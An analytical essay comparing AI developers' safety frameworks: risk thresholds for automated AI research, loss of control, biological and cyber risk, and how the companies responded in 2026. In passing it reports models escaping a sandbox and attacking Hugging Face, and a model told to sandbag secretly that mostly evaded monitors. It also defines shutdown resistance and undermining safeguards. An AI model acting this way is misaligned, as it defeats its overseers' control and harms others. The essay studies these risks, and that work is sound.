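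The other companies are less confident than Google. OpenAI warns that automation may upset the current balance between attack and defence. Meta treats the question as open and promises to study how a model's abilities affect each side once the model reaches the relevant threshold. It would also consider giving defenders special access to such a model. These positions can be reconciled, since attackers might gain at first and defenders catch up later, but they could lead companies with the same risk tolerance to act at different points.

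Google's reference to the cost of innovation also suggests that it weighs harm against that cost rather than applying a fixed limit. An outsider would need Google's estimates of the cost, q, H and a to calculate its tolerance, but Google gives none of them.

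## Thresholds for automated AI research and loss of control compared

The word "autonomy" covers two hazards in these frameworks. A model could do so much AI research that AI advances faster than people can test and govern new systems. A model could also act against its developer's intent, for example by sabotaging work that people rely on it to do. Faster research could be dangerous even if every model did exactly what its developer wanted, so the two hazards need separate comparisons.

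OpenAI once combined automated AI research and loss of control in a category called Model Autonomy. In April 2025, it gave AI self-improvement its own High and Critical thresholds because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration is a distinct risk that needs different tests. It moved the risks from models that act alone for long periods, or that copy themselves and acquire resources, to its list of research topics because it thought it did not yet understand them well enough. Google covers both hazards under one heading, and Meta treats very fast research as one way to lose control of AI.

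### AI research: what each company measures

| Threshold | What has to happen | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research and development | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a major cause | The pace Anthropic would expect, and the fastest extended pace it has seen without significant help from AI |
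| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Google, ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | "Historical rates" |
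| Google, ML R&D automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of "any team" at Google that focuses on improving AI capabilities | The team's work, at roughly comparable cost |
| Meta, Loss of Control 1 | AI development speeds up until new abilities and behaviours emerge faster than Meta can evaluate them (one of two scenarios) | The speed of Meta's evaluations |

Anthropic's threshold also covers energy, robotics, weapons development and other fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, because it considers this easier to assess and thinks that automating AI research could quickly lead to the dangers in the other fields.

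### Twofold against fivefold

Anthropic and OpenAI both give a figure for how much AI progress has to speed up, but comparing the figures requires a common unit. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its earlier models. It gives four weeks as an example of a fifth of the time a generation took in 2024, so a generation then took about 20 weeks.

| Pace of progress | Weeks per generation | Generations per year |
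|---|---|---|
| 2024 pace | 20 | 2.6 |
| Twice the 2024 pace | 10 | 5.2 |
| Five times the 2024 pace | 4 | 13 |

If both companies measured from the 2024 pace, Anthropic's threshold would be twice that pace and OpenAI's Critical threshold would be five times it, so a model that tripled the pace would cross only Anthropic's. How much more risk OpenAI would be accepting depends on how harm grows with speed. The increase over the 2024 pace is four times as large at OpenAI's threshold as at Anthropic's. If harm is proportional to that increase, OpenAI would accept four times as much risk. If harm grows with the square of the increase, perhaps because testers fall further and further behind, OpenAI would accept 16 times as much. Neither company publishes an estimate of how harm grows with speed.

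However, the companies measure from different baselines. For Anthropic, progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. If buying a lot of computing power raised the faster of these two rates to 1.5 times the 2024 pace, Anthropic's threshold would be three times the 2024 pace. If the faster rate were 2.5 times the 2024 pace, the threshold would be five times the 2024 pace, the same as OpenAI's.

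Anthropic and OpenAI also require different evidence. Anthropic counts a doubling that it observes or expects, and it only has to be "plausible" that automation is substantially responsible. OpenAI's fivefold pace has to last for several months. If that means three months, OpenAI can confirm the finding only after more than three generations of models, or as much progress as 65 weeks would bring at the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. Its leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, could trigger the threshold sooner.

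However, one of Anthropic's conditions makes its threshold harder to meet. The trend has to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, so a doubling that then levelled off might not count. OpenAI has no such condition, although a fivefold pace that lasted for months would worry most people whether or not it kept rising.

### What counts as progress

Anthropic uses an example to explain what it means by doubling the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year, developers train models with three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, which together is like a ninefold increase in computing power. Two normal years would then bring an increase of 9 × 9, or 81 times, so a company that doubles the rate of progress achieves an 81-fold increase in one year, rather than the 18-fold increase that comes from doubling nine.

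More generally, if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by G, then a pace s times as fast multiplies it by:

G^s

With Anthropic's figures, OpenAI's fivefold pace would mean 9^5, or about 59,000-fold, if it lasted a whole year.

Most of that gain would have to come from better methods, since chips and power plants take time to build. If computing power still grows only threefold a year, an 81-fold increase requires a 27-fold gain in efficiency, which is three normal years of efficiency gains in one. The fivefold pace would require nine years' worth. In this example, the gap between what automated researchers must achieve to reach each threshold is therefore larger than the gap between two and five.

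Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. One reason is that researchers spend time waiting. Suppose a 20-week generation consists of 10 weeks of researchers' work and 10 weeks of training runs that nobody can shorten. A model that makes the researchers k times as fast cuts the total to 10 + 10/k weeks.

| Speed of researchers' work | Weeks per generation | Pace of progress |
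|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 15 | 1.3 |
| Five times as fast | 12 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2 |

Even infinitely fast researchers could only just reach Anthropic's doubling and could never reach OpenAI's fivefold pace, so OpenAI would have to rely on its other indicator to recognize fully automated research. The waiting time may be much shorter in reality, and better methods might also shorten the training runs, but a developer's view of these delays affects how soon it expects a model to cross either threshold.

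The two companies also measure progress differently. Anthropic uses the rate of improvement in models' overall capabilities. OpenAI uses the time needed for an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, which may have come unusually quickly. OpenAI said in the same framework that advances in reasoning let it develop better models more often and sometimes with less training. If 2024 was a fast year, five times its pace is an even more demanding threshold than it appears. Nobody outside the companies can say how many improvements of that size Anthropic makes in a normal year.

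### OpenAI's earlier threshold and its halt

OpenAI first acts at its High threshold, which comes before its fivefold line and probably before Anthropic's doubling. In the example above, an engineering assistant that doubled every researcher's speed would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. OpenAI says it acts this early so that security and safety work is well under way before a model reaches Critical. Anthropic has no earlier threshold for AI research, though it acknowledges that adding one with lighter requirements "may be sensible".

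As a model improves, OpenAI might act first, by strengthening security at High. Anthropic would then take precautions such as ambitious security research and complete logs of its internal AI work, before OpenAI halted development at Critical. Ranking the developers by who acts first would therefore make OpenAI look more cautious, even though Anthropic looks more cautious by the published multiples.

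Comparing two with five therefore means comparing the point where Anthropic adds precautions with the point where OpenAI stops. A single company could set these points at different levels without being inconsistent, as safety regulators do with their lower and upper limits.

OpenAI's leaders don't sound indifferent to the hazard. OpenAI quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the rapid rise of machine intelligence, including possible recursive self-improvement, calls for "extreme caution". But a company can call for caution and still set a high threshold, especially if it expects to detect the danger in advance.

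### Replacing researchers and outrunning evaluations

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can also conclude that a model has crossed a threshold based on the work it can do, without waiting for progress to speed up. Their standards differ on cost and quality. Suppose a company's researchers cost $1 billion a year and AI could do all their work equally well for $3 billion. This would meet Anthropic's standard, which allows AI to cost up to five times as much. It probably wouldn't meet Google's, which requires costs to be approximately comparable, or OpenAI's, which requires a superhuman research scientist.

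Anthropic therefore appears to act earliest on full replacement, but Google's phrase "any team" makes this uncertain. It could mean that a model must be able to replace every team, in which case Google's level probably comes later than Anthropic's, or just one team, in which case Google's could come first because some teams' work is easier to automate. Google recommends its strictest security for models at this level, which suggests that it means every team. Anthropic's threshold could still come later if safety research proved harder to automate, because it covers all of the company's research scientists and engineers, presumably including those who work on safety, while Google counts only teams that improve capabilities.

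Google's acceleration level gives no figure. "Substantially" could mean 1.2 times the historical pace or three times, and Google doesn't say which historical period it means. The level also requires the acceleration to have already happened, whereas Anthropic can act on a forecast.

Meta's scenario depends on how fast it can evaluate models. If Meta needs six weeks to evaluate each generation, it can keep up with the 2024 pace of one generation every 20 weeks, but it starts to fall behind at about 3.3 times that pace, which is between a doubling and OpenAI's fivefold threshold. If it needs 12 weeks, it falls behind at 1.7 times the 2024 pace, before a doubling.

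This is a sensible way to define the hazard, because faster research is less dangerous if evaluations speed up too. But it makes the threshold easy to move. Meta could stay below it by hiring more testers, which would improve safety, but also by testing less thoroughly. To infer Meta's risk tolerance, an outsider would need to know how long its evaluations take and how much they find.

Of the four companies, only OpenAI names a level of acceleration in AI research at which it would halt development. Anthropic's threshold requires less acceleration than OpenAI's Critical level, unless Anthropic's normal pace is at least 2.5 times OpenAI's. The wording of the thresholds doesn't support a ranking of the four companies on AI research.

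### Loss of control: four kinds of definition

Meta defines loss of control most clearly, as a situation in which people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could significantly affect the world. The companies' thresholds concern different stages leading up to that situation.

| Company | What the threshold describes | Strength of evidence | Harm it mentions |
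|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI systems that people rely on heavily, with extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive | It is "plausible" that the systems could carry out sabotage | Irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Google | A model with enough situational awareness and stealth to threaten human control | Google "cannot rule out" that the model could do so | Human control significantly undermined |
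| Meta | Loss of the ability to evaluate AI safety before deployment, or to monitor AI behaviour in operation | The model could substantially contribute to a scenario | None listed |
| OpenAI | No High or Critical threshold | None stated | Severe harm, for self-replicating models |

Anthropic's threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A model might be below the threshold if it answers customers' questions, but would be above it if it wrote the code that trains its successors. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mainly to systems inside large AI companies at first, and later perhaps to those in governments. A model can cross the threshold without being misaligned, as long as it could plausibly do the damage if something directed it towards that goal, deliberately or by accident.

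Google's Stealth and Situational Awareness level is a Tracked level, so the harm may be less than severe. Situational awareness is the ability to find and use relevant details about where the model is running, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. Google's definition doesn't require anyone to rely on the model, so a capable model that nobody has yet used for important work could reach Google's level and remain below Anthropic's. A less stealthy model with access to everything a company owns could cross Anthropic's threshold first.

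"Cannot rule out" is also an unusual standard because it places the burden on Google to show that a model is safe. A model should therefore be treated as crossing the threshold if there are no good tests for the danger. Anthropic's "plausible" is similar, though it applies only once someone finds the danger credible. Both standards let the companies act at a very low probability of harm. If a threshold requires action at a 1 in 1,000 chance, the risk just below it is small, but neither company says what probability would be low enough to rule sabotage out.

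Meta focuses on the means of control it has today. It assumes that many ways of losing control involve the failure of the same few mechanisms, and its two outcomes are the failures it thinks it can identify and measure. The ability to evaluate AI safety could fail because research moves too fast, as in the scenario above, or because a model's behaviour in tests consistently doesn't predict its behaviour in use. Meta deliberately doesn't list the resulting harms, many of which it considers unforeseeable. It assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow, because an AI system beyond human control would at some point stop working as intended.

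OpenAI has four research topics that bear on control:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, without human direction, that is sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack.
- Sandbagging is performing significantly differently in tests than in real conditions.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, and to commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm.
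- Undermining safeguards is acting to weaken the precautions that OpenAI has placed on the model.

OpenAI's listed response to long-range autonomy is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that has reached High or Critical in a tracked category, such as biology. Its precautions against loss of control thus depend largely on a model first being dangerous in some other way. That may work well enough in practice, since a model able to escape its developer's control would probably also be good at hacking.

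OpenAI's lack of a threshold for loss of control is weak evidence that it tolerates the risk, for the same reason that Anthropic's lack of one for cyberattacks is. OpenAI sets thresholds only for hazards that meet five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure the hazard, so a severe hazard could still have no threshold. OpenAI also says that its governance document and the Preparedness Framework together set out its practices, and the governance document covers loss of control.

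### Why likelihood and severity are hardest to infer here

Cyberattacks and even biological attacks have happened before, but a catastrophic loss of control has not, so its probability can't be estimated from past frequency. Smaller incidents provide some evidence about how models behave. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, for example, some models acted against real targets. But those models were working on a hacking challenge, so the rate at which they did this can't be converted into a yearly probability of catastrophe.

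The harm is also several steps removed from the model. Anthropic's threshold concerns sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe, so an estimate of the risk has to include a probability of changing another probability. Suppose that a model at the threshold has a 1% chance of attempting such sabotage in a year, that an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, and that success raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the expected harm is:

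0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000 deaths a year

If each of the three probabilities is ten times lower, the answer is 10 deaths a year. Informed people could easily disagree by that much about each one. Meta acknowledges that experts disagree considerably even about how and when AI's abilities will develop. Differences in belief alone could therefore change the implied tolerance for loss of control a thousandfold.

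Faster AI research causes harm just as indirectly. Google says its research levels mark the point where models may reduce society's ability to manage AI risks, and it describes them as a risk factor for misuse, misalignment and wider disruption. To quantify the harm, an outsider would have to estimate how much worse each of those hazards becomes when society has less time to prepare. OpenAI describes its High level as a milestone by which it needs to have made progress on safety research, operations and security, without naming a specific harm.

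The thresholds for AI research also refer to the companies' own employees. Anthropic must judge whether models could replace its staff, OpenAI whether they help its researchers, and Google whether they could automate its teams' work. The same model might reach the threshold at a company with many routine engineering jobs but not at one whose small staff does mostly original work. A company could also shift its own threshold by changing its staff. If Anthropic automated the easiest jobs and kept only its most inventive researchers, models would have to be more capable to replace everyone who remained. OpenAI avoids some of this problem by using 2024 as its baseline.

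The leading developer would also accept far more risk than a developer two years behind if both set their thresholds at the same multiple of their pace of progress. If the leader doubles its pace, the most advanced AI in the world improves twice as fast, while the other developer would mostly reproduce abilities that already exist elsewhere by doubling its own.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. They can run a hacking test such as Cybench on any company's model, but they can't observe how much faster Google's researchers work. Google says it may use information about its own progress to decide whether a model is near its research levels. It argues this is reliable because it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than it does. That is a reasonable argument for trusting Google's internal evidence, but outsiders still depend on what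 the company chooses to disclose.

### Thresholds that models reached in 2026

The clearest public finding is in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a 17 November safety report on two new models. It concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reported.

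Astra's rating means that OpenAI judges the model to be at least as useful as giving each of its researchers a very capable engineering assistant. Astra remains below Critical for self-improvement, so the halt for that hazard doesn't apply. OpenAI described Astra as the first model at this level that it was deploying externally, so a model used only inside the company may have reached the level earlier. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported on 7 September that OpenAI's agents were taking on complex tasks and speeding up experiments across its research teams. This suggests that the acceleration began well before the November rating, although a research milestone isn't a finding under the framework.

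The release of Sol gives a lower bound on OpenAI's tolerance, since OpenAI accepted whatever acceleration a model just short of High might cause. The bound is rough because Sol's ratings for hacking and biology required strong safeguards anyway. Because of those ratings, OpenAI's listed response for long-range autonomy, the report on safeguards against misalignment, also applies to both models.

For loss of control, Anthropic's August rating of misalignment risk as "low" describes the risk that remains after safeguards. A system could be well above Anthropic's threshold and still be rated low if the company monitored it closely, so readers can't infer from the rating where the system stands relative to the threshold.

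Disclosure rules affect how much outsiders can learn from such findings. Meta promises a public report with a risk rating for each new frontier model it releases, but it shares its assessments of internal use with the relevant authorities, in summary form and where appropriate. Google aims to inform governments if a model at a Critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and says it may consider telling other organizations. Automated research happens mostly inside companies, often with unreleased models, so a model could cross one of these thresholds months before the public hears of it.

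## What developers accept after a threshold is crossed

A capability threshold limits only the risk from models that stay below it. When a model crosses the threshold, its developer adds safeguards and may then release it, so the risk the developer accepts depends on how much harm the safeguards prevent. If R is the model's inherent risk and e is the fraction of harm that safeguards prevent, the residual risk is:

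(1 − e) × R

Suppose that one developer adds safeguards early, when its model would cause 5 expected deaths a year, but they prevent only half the harm. Another developer waits until 20 expected deaths a year, but its safeguards prevent 95% of the harm. If both release every model once the safeguards are on, they accept the following risks, in expected deaths a year:

| Inherent risk of the model | Accepted by the early developer | Accepted by the late developer |
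|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 19 | 9.5 | 19 |
| 40 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 | 50 | 5 |

The early developer is four times as cautious as the late developer, judged by its threshold. But once its models' inherent risk exceeds 40 deaths a year, it accepts more than 20 deaths a year, the level the late developer accepts just below its own threshold. After crossing that threshold, the late developer wouldn't accept 20 deaths a year again until its models' inherent risk reached 400.

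### The written criteria

Each of the four companies has a written standard for judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and none promises to release every model that has safeguards.

| Company | What the safeguards must achieve | What waits until they do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In its own plans for weapons, protection at least as good as today's | Leadership decides case by case |
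| OpenAI | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | External release at High, and further development at Critical |
| Google | Leave only an acceptable increase in the likelihood of severe harm | External release |
| Meta | Reduce the risk to that of a moderate model | Release |

Meta's standard is the easiest to express in symbols. A moderate model is one below Meta's threshold, so the residual risk of a stronger model must not exceed R(c∗), the risk at the threshold. The safeguards must therefore prevent at least this fraction of the harm:

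e = 1 − R(c∗)/R

If the risk at the threshold is 5 deaths a year, a model with an inherent risk of 10 needs safeguards that prevent half the harm, and one with an inherent risk of 100 needs safeguards that prevent 95%. A developer that followed this rule would have the same tolerance on both sides of the threshold, so it could not end up in the early developer's position in the table above.

Anthropic's own plan for weapons has nearly the opposite structure. Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now, which sets a minimum for e but no limit on the residual risk. If the protections prevent 90% of the harm and the inherent risk rises from 10 deaths a year to 100, the residual risk rises from 1 to 10 without Anthropic breaking its promise. Anthropic would still have to explain in its Risk Reports why the higher residual risk is justified.

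The "strong argument" standard that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry for novel weapons is stricter than its own commitments because it limits the residual risk itself, though not numerically. Anthropic therefore has two implied risk tolerances, one if its rivals accept the same limit and a higher one if they don't. Comparing its industry standard with another company's own commitments would make Anthropic look more cautious than it is.

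Google asks for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Writing the argument down lets other people at the company challenge it, but a good safety case can be written for almost any risk tolerance. Convincing evidence that a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a severe attack would satisfy a company that accepts 1 in 1,000, but not one that accepts only 1 in 100,000. Google's security levels address a separate route to harm, in which someone steals a model's weights and trains away its refusals.

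OpenAI's staff list the ways severe harm could happen, choose safeguards for each, and set a minimum level of performance for each safeguard. They record the results in an internal Safeguards Report, which should include an assessment of the residual risk. OpenAI has presumably written such an assessment for every released model that it treats as High or Critical, perhaps in words rather than numbers. It publishes only a summary of the report.

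OpenAI's halt at Critical lasts only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards and security controls, which it could do without building them. A separate rule partly closes this gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development. OpenAI has since moved towards Google's approach. In September 2026, it said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

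### What a refusal rate says about harm

Meta's example figures for safeguards, 80% safe responses and 40% under attack, refer to BioTIER, a test of harmful and harmless requests about biology. The non-profit SecureBio ran BioTIER on two of OpenAI's models, which allows a rare cross-company comparison of OpenAI's safeguards with Meta's example figures.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model OpenAI had already released, refused 66.2%. Astra would narrowly meet Meta's 80%, but Sol would not. Astra also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with Sol's 99%.

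This is some evidence, though not strong, that OpenAI accepted weaker refusals with Sol than Meta's example would allow. Meta offers the figures only as an illustration and may score borderline answers differently. SecureBio counted answers without real substance as refusals and noted that the answers that got through varied in risk. A refusal rate also doesn't capture the full effect of OpenAI's account bans and conversation monitoring.

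Converting a refusal rate into e, the fraction of harm prevented, is much harder than comparing two refusal rates. Suppose that each harmful request has a 17.1% chance of getting through, as with Astra on BioTIER, and that attempts are independent:

- An attacker who needs one answer and can try ten times succeeds about 85% of the time.
- An attacker who needs five different answers and gets one try at each succeeds about once in 6,800 times.
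- An attacker who needs five different answers and gets ten tries at each succeeds about 44% of the time.

The same refusal rate could stop almost all attackers or barely half of them, depending on how many answers an attack requires and how quickly the developer bans people who keep asking. In its threat model for biology, OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer slipping through because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with troubleshooting. That may be right for novices, but a skilled scientist might need only one or two answers.

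### When rivals' models affect the decision

The calculations so far treat each developer's decision as independent of what its rivals release, but the frameworks don't. In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with safety frameworks referred, directly or indirectly, to the risk their models add compared with competitors' models. The six included all four companies compared here, although three of the four have since revised their frameworks.

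OpenAI has the most detailed clause. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own safeguards on three conditions. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it must announce the change, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. Even when OpenAI hasn't invoked the clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

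Williams and colleagues trace Anthropic's clause to 2023, when Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The current policy instead requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when an argument of this kind plays a major part in a decision. Google's September 2025 version let the company relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta's old standard depended on whether a catastrophe would happen without "this particular model", and part of Meta's definition of critical risk still uses this test.

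The companies' main reason is that a safeguard achieves little if an attacker can use another model instead. Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can achieve less when a rival's model is unguarded, and Google wrote that some precautions benefit society only if every relevant developer adopts them. Williams and colleagues suspected that the companies also worried that safeguards would put them at a competitive disadvantage, though none gave this reason in its framework. OpenAI has since argued openly that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and it wants developers to agree on when they must show that their safeguards work.

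These clauses make a developer's tolerance depend on what others have released. The futility argument also holds only if attackers can easily switch models, and Williams and colleagues doubt that they always can. Some attackers won't know that the riskier model exists, and others may struggle to run it. Suppose unguarded models would lead to 40 expected deaths a year if every would-be attacker used one. A rival releases such a model, but the attackers who would cause 12 of those deaths can't or don't use it. A developer adds 1.2 expected deaths a year if its safeguards prevent 90% of the harm from this group, and 12 if it drops its safeguards because the rival has none.

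Attackers might also combine two models with different strengths. The argument is even weaker for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model itself. If one unguarded model has a 1% chance of escaping control, adding a second one nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

A developer also has to know what its rival's model can do and how well the rival has protected it. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess their own models, and that competitors keep some safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure has an incentive to overrate a rival's model and underrate the rival's safeguards. OpenAI's third condition limits the damage, but it only requires OpenAI to be more protective than the least careful developer, which is a very low bar if that developer has no safeguards.

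Outsiders who infer a developer's risk tolerance from a release should record which rival models were available at the time, because the same developer might refuse the same risk if it had fewer competitors.

### Three early decisions on biological weapons

The wording of the thresholds for known weapons modestly supported the view that OpenAI tolerates no more risk than Anthropic does from models helping novices. If so, we would expect OpenAI to act when its models reach the same level of ability or a lower one.

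In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections, the stricter security and safeguards against weapons misuse that its policy then required above the threshold. According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic was still determining whether the model was above the threshold, and explained that such evaluations are "inherently challenging" and take longer as models approach a threshold.

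The following month, OpenAI described how it was strengthening its safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as its first model to reach that threshold. It too did so without firm evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Anthropic therefore acted about two months before OpenAI. This slightly weakens the ranking but doesn't overturn it, because the companies were judging different models. Both also acted before they knew whether they had to, so neither decision shows exactly where the company thinks its threshold is.

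Google's decision is harder to compare with the others. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for its first CBRN uplift level, and it released the model with precautions against misuse. Without knowing how large a safety buffer the alert threshold provides, an outsider can't tell whether Google acted earlier or later than other developers. Google's place in the ranking, which the wording of its threshold left open, therefore remains uncertain.

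Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, from July 2026, can't be used to test the ranking either. Under Meta's rule, any model it releases must pose no more risk than a moderate one, either because the model lacks dangerous abilities or because safeguards reduce its risk to that level. The release shows only that Meta believed the model met this standard, not which of the two reasons applied. Outsiders would still need to know how much risk Meta attributes to a moderate model.

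### "Cannot rule out" as a standard

Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 both acted because they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. A developer could instead wait for positive evidence of a crossing, and this choice can matter more than how the threshold is worded.

Suppose two companies have the same written threshold, set at 100 on a scale of model ability, and their tests have a standard error of 10 points. If one company adds safeguards unless it is 95% sure that a model is below the threshold, it acts at a measured score of about 84. If the other waits until it is 95% sure that the model is above the threshold, it acts at about 116, which is 32 points higher.

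If the first company improves its tests and halves the error, it adds safeguards later, at about 92, while accepting the same chance of missing a dangerous model. An outsider who saw only the delay might conclude that the company had become more tolerant of risk.

The standard has a clear advantage when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Adding safeguards to a harmless model inconveniences some users, while leaving them off a dangerous one could lead to thousands of deaths. The standard also gives companies a reason to develop good tests, since a company that can't measure a danger has to assume it is present.

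But once safeguards are in place, a company has less reason to find out whether it needs them. More than a year after its first High rating in biology, OpenAI still describes Astra's rating as precautionary. Astra exceeded OpenAI's line for concern on three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI says that laboratory studies could change its conclusion. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reports that by December 2025, OpenAI was assuming that its new models could pose a high risk. When a developer treats every strong model as High, the High threshold no longer distinguishes between them, and the acceptance criteria alone determine how much risk the developer accepts.

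OpenAI seems to apply a different standard to the Critical threshold for biology. It concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical because it scored below the line on all four of the new tests. On a test of predicting how well variants of a harmless virus will assemble, Astra scored 0.528 against a line of 0.600. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts on several of the lines, but it calls them preliminary and says such lines are hard to set. Failing four uncertain tests is reasonable evidence that a model lacks an ability, but it does not rule the ability out.

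Ruling out a capability also requires the model to try its best on the tests. In one set of experiments, OpenAI told Astra to underperform secretly, and the company's monitors mostly failed to detect it. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed without being told to. It reported no evidence that Astra had done this in its biology tests.

### Cyberattacks: Anthropic's limits and OpenAI's release

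Developers' written policies and their conduct differ most on cyberattacks. Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its main policy, but it kept Mythos 5 from general release because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds and promises to halt development at the higher one, but it released Astra to the public less than four weeks after announcing that the model might have reached that higher threshold. Someone who had read only the frameworks would have expected Anthropic to be the more permissive company.

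Anthropic's decision therefore weakens any ranking that treats a missing threshold as evidence of a high tolerance. It doesn't show that Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI overall, because Anthropic limited who could use the model, while OpenAI let most people use it and limited what it would do for them. OpenAI's approach leaves little risk if its safeguards hold against a very large number of users. Anthropic's approach depends less on refusals and more on choosing trustworthy partners.

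### What OpenAI paused for Astra

The slowdown began before OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, as Fortune (2026) reported. Astra was not involved. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training, and events then moved quickly:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
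| After the July attack | Paused some frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many other Astra workloads |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
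| 1 September | Concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI halted less work than its framework called for. On 18 August, it said that some training and evaluation of Astra already met the new requirements, and it was also running smaller training experiments to check how models behaved. It paused the remaining workloads until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

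Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as something the framework required, which is defensible in two ways. In August, OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, so the formal halt may not have applied. Alternatively, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards, listing the new controls on 7 August may have been enough to end it, in which case a halt could last less than a day.

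A stricter reader would reply that "halt" means stop, and that OpenAI had promised extra safeguards during development even for models it only forecast would reach Critical. OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before it had a Critical model, but the April 2025 version was still in force when it reached that level. It was therefore setting the standard for a Critical model while developing one.

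The pause is better evidence of a limit than a promise would be, because it disrupted OpenAI's work. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. However, the two-week pause in training followed the attack on Hugging Face, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also linked the slowdown to a model that had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI might have paused some of the same work without any Critical threshold. The slowdown therefore reflects its tolerance for a recurrence of a known failure as well as for the risks named in the framework.

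### What OpenAI changed and released

OpenAI made it harder for models to reach the internet from its research systems, encrypted Astra's saved versions, and began monitoring all internal use of the model with tools. If staff who receive an urgent alert can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI also required new versions of the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use them as coding agents.

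For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI reserved Astra's more advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers at first, and then for vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for sample code that exploits a flaw when they came from ordinary users, and 92% when they came from users in the programme. As long as the safeguards worked, the Critical model's most dangerous abilities were largely unavailable to the public.

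OpenAI accepted a loss of usefulness too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted its access limits would also block some legitimate work to fix security flaws.

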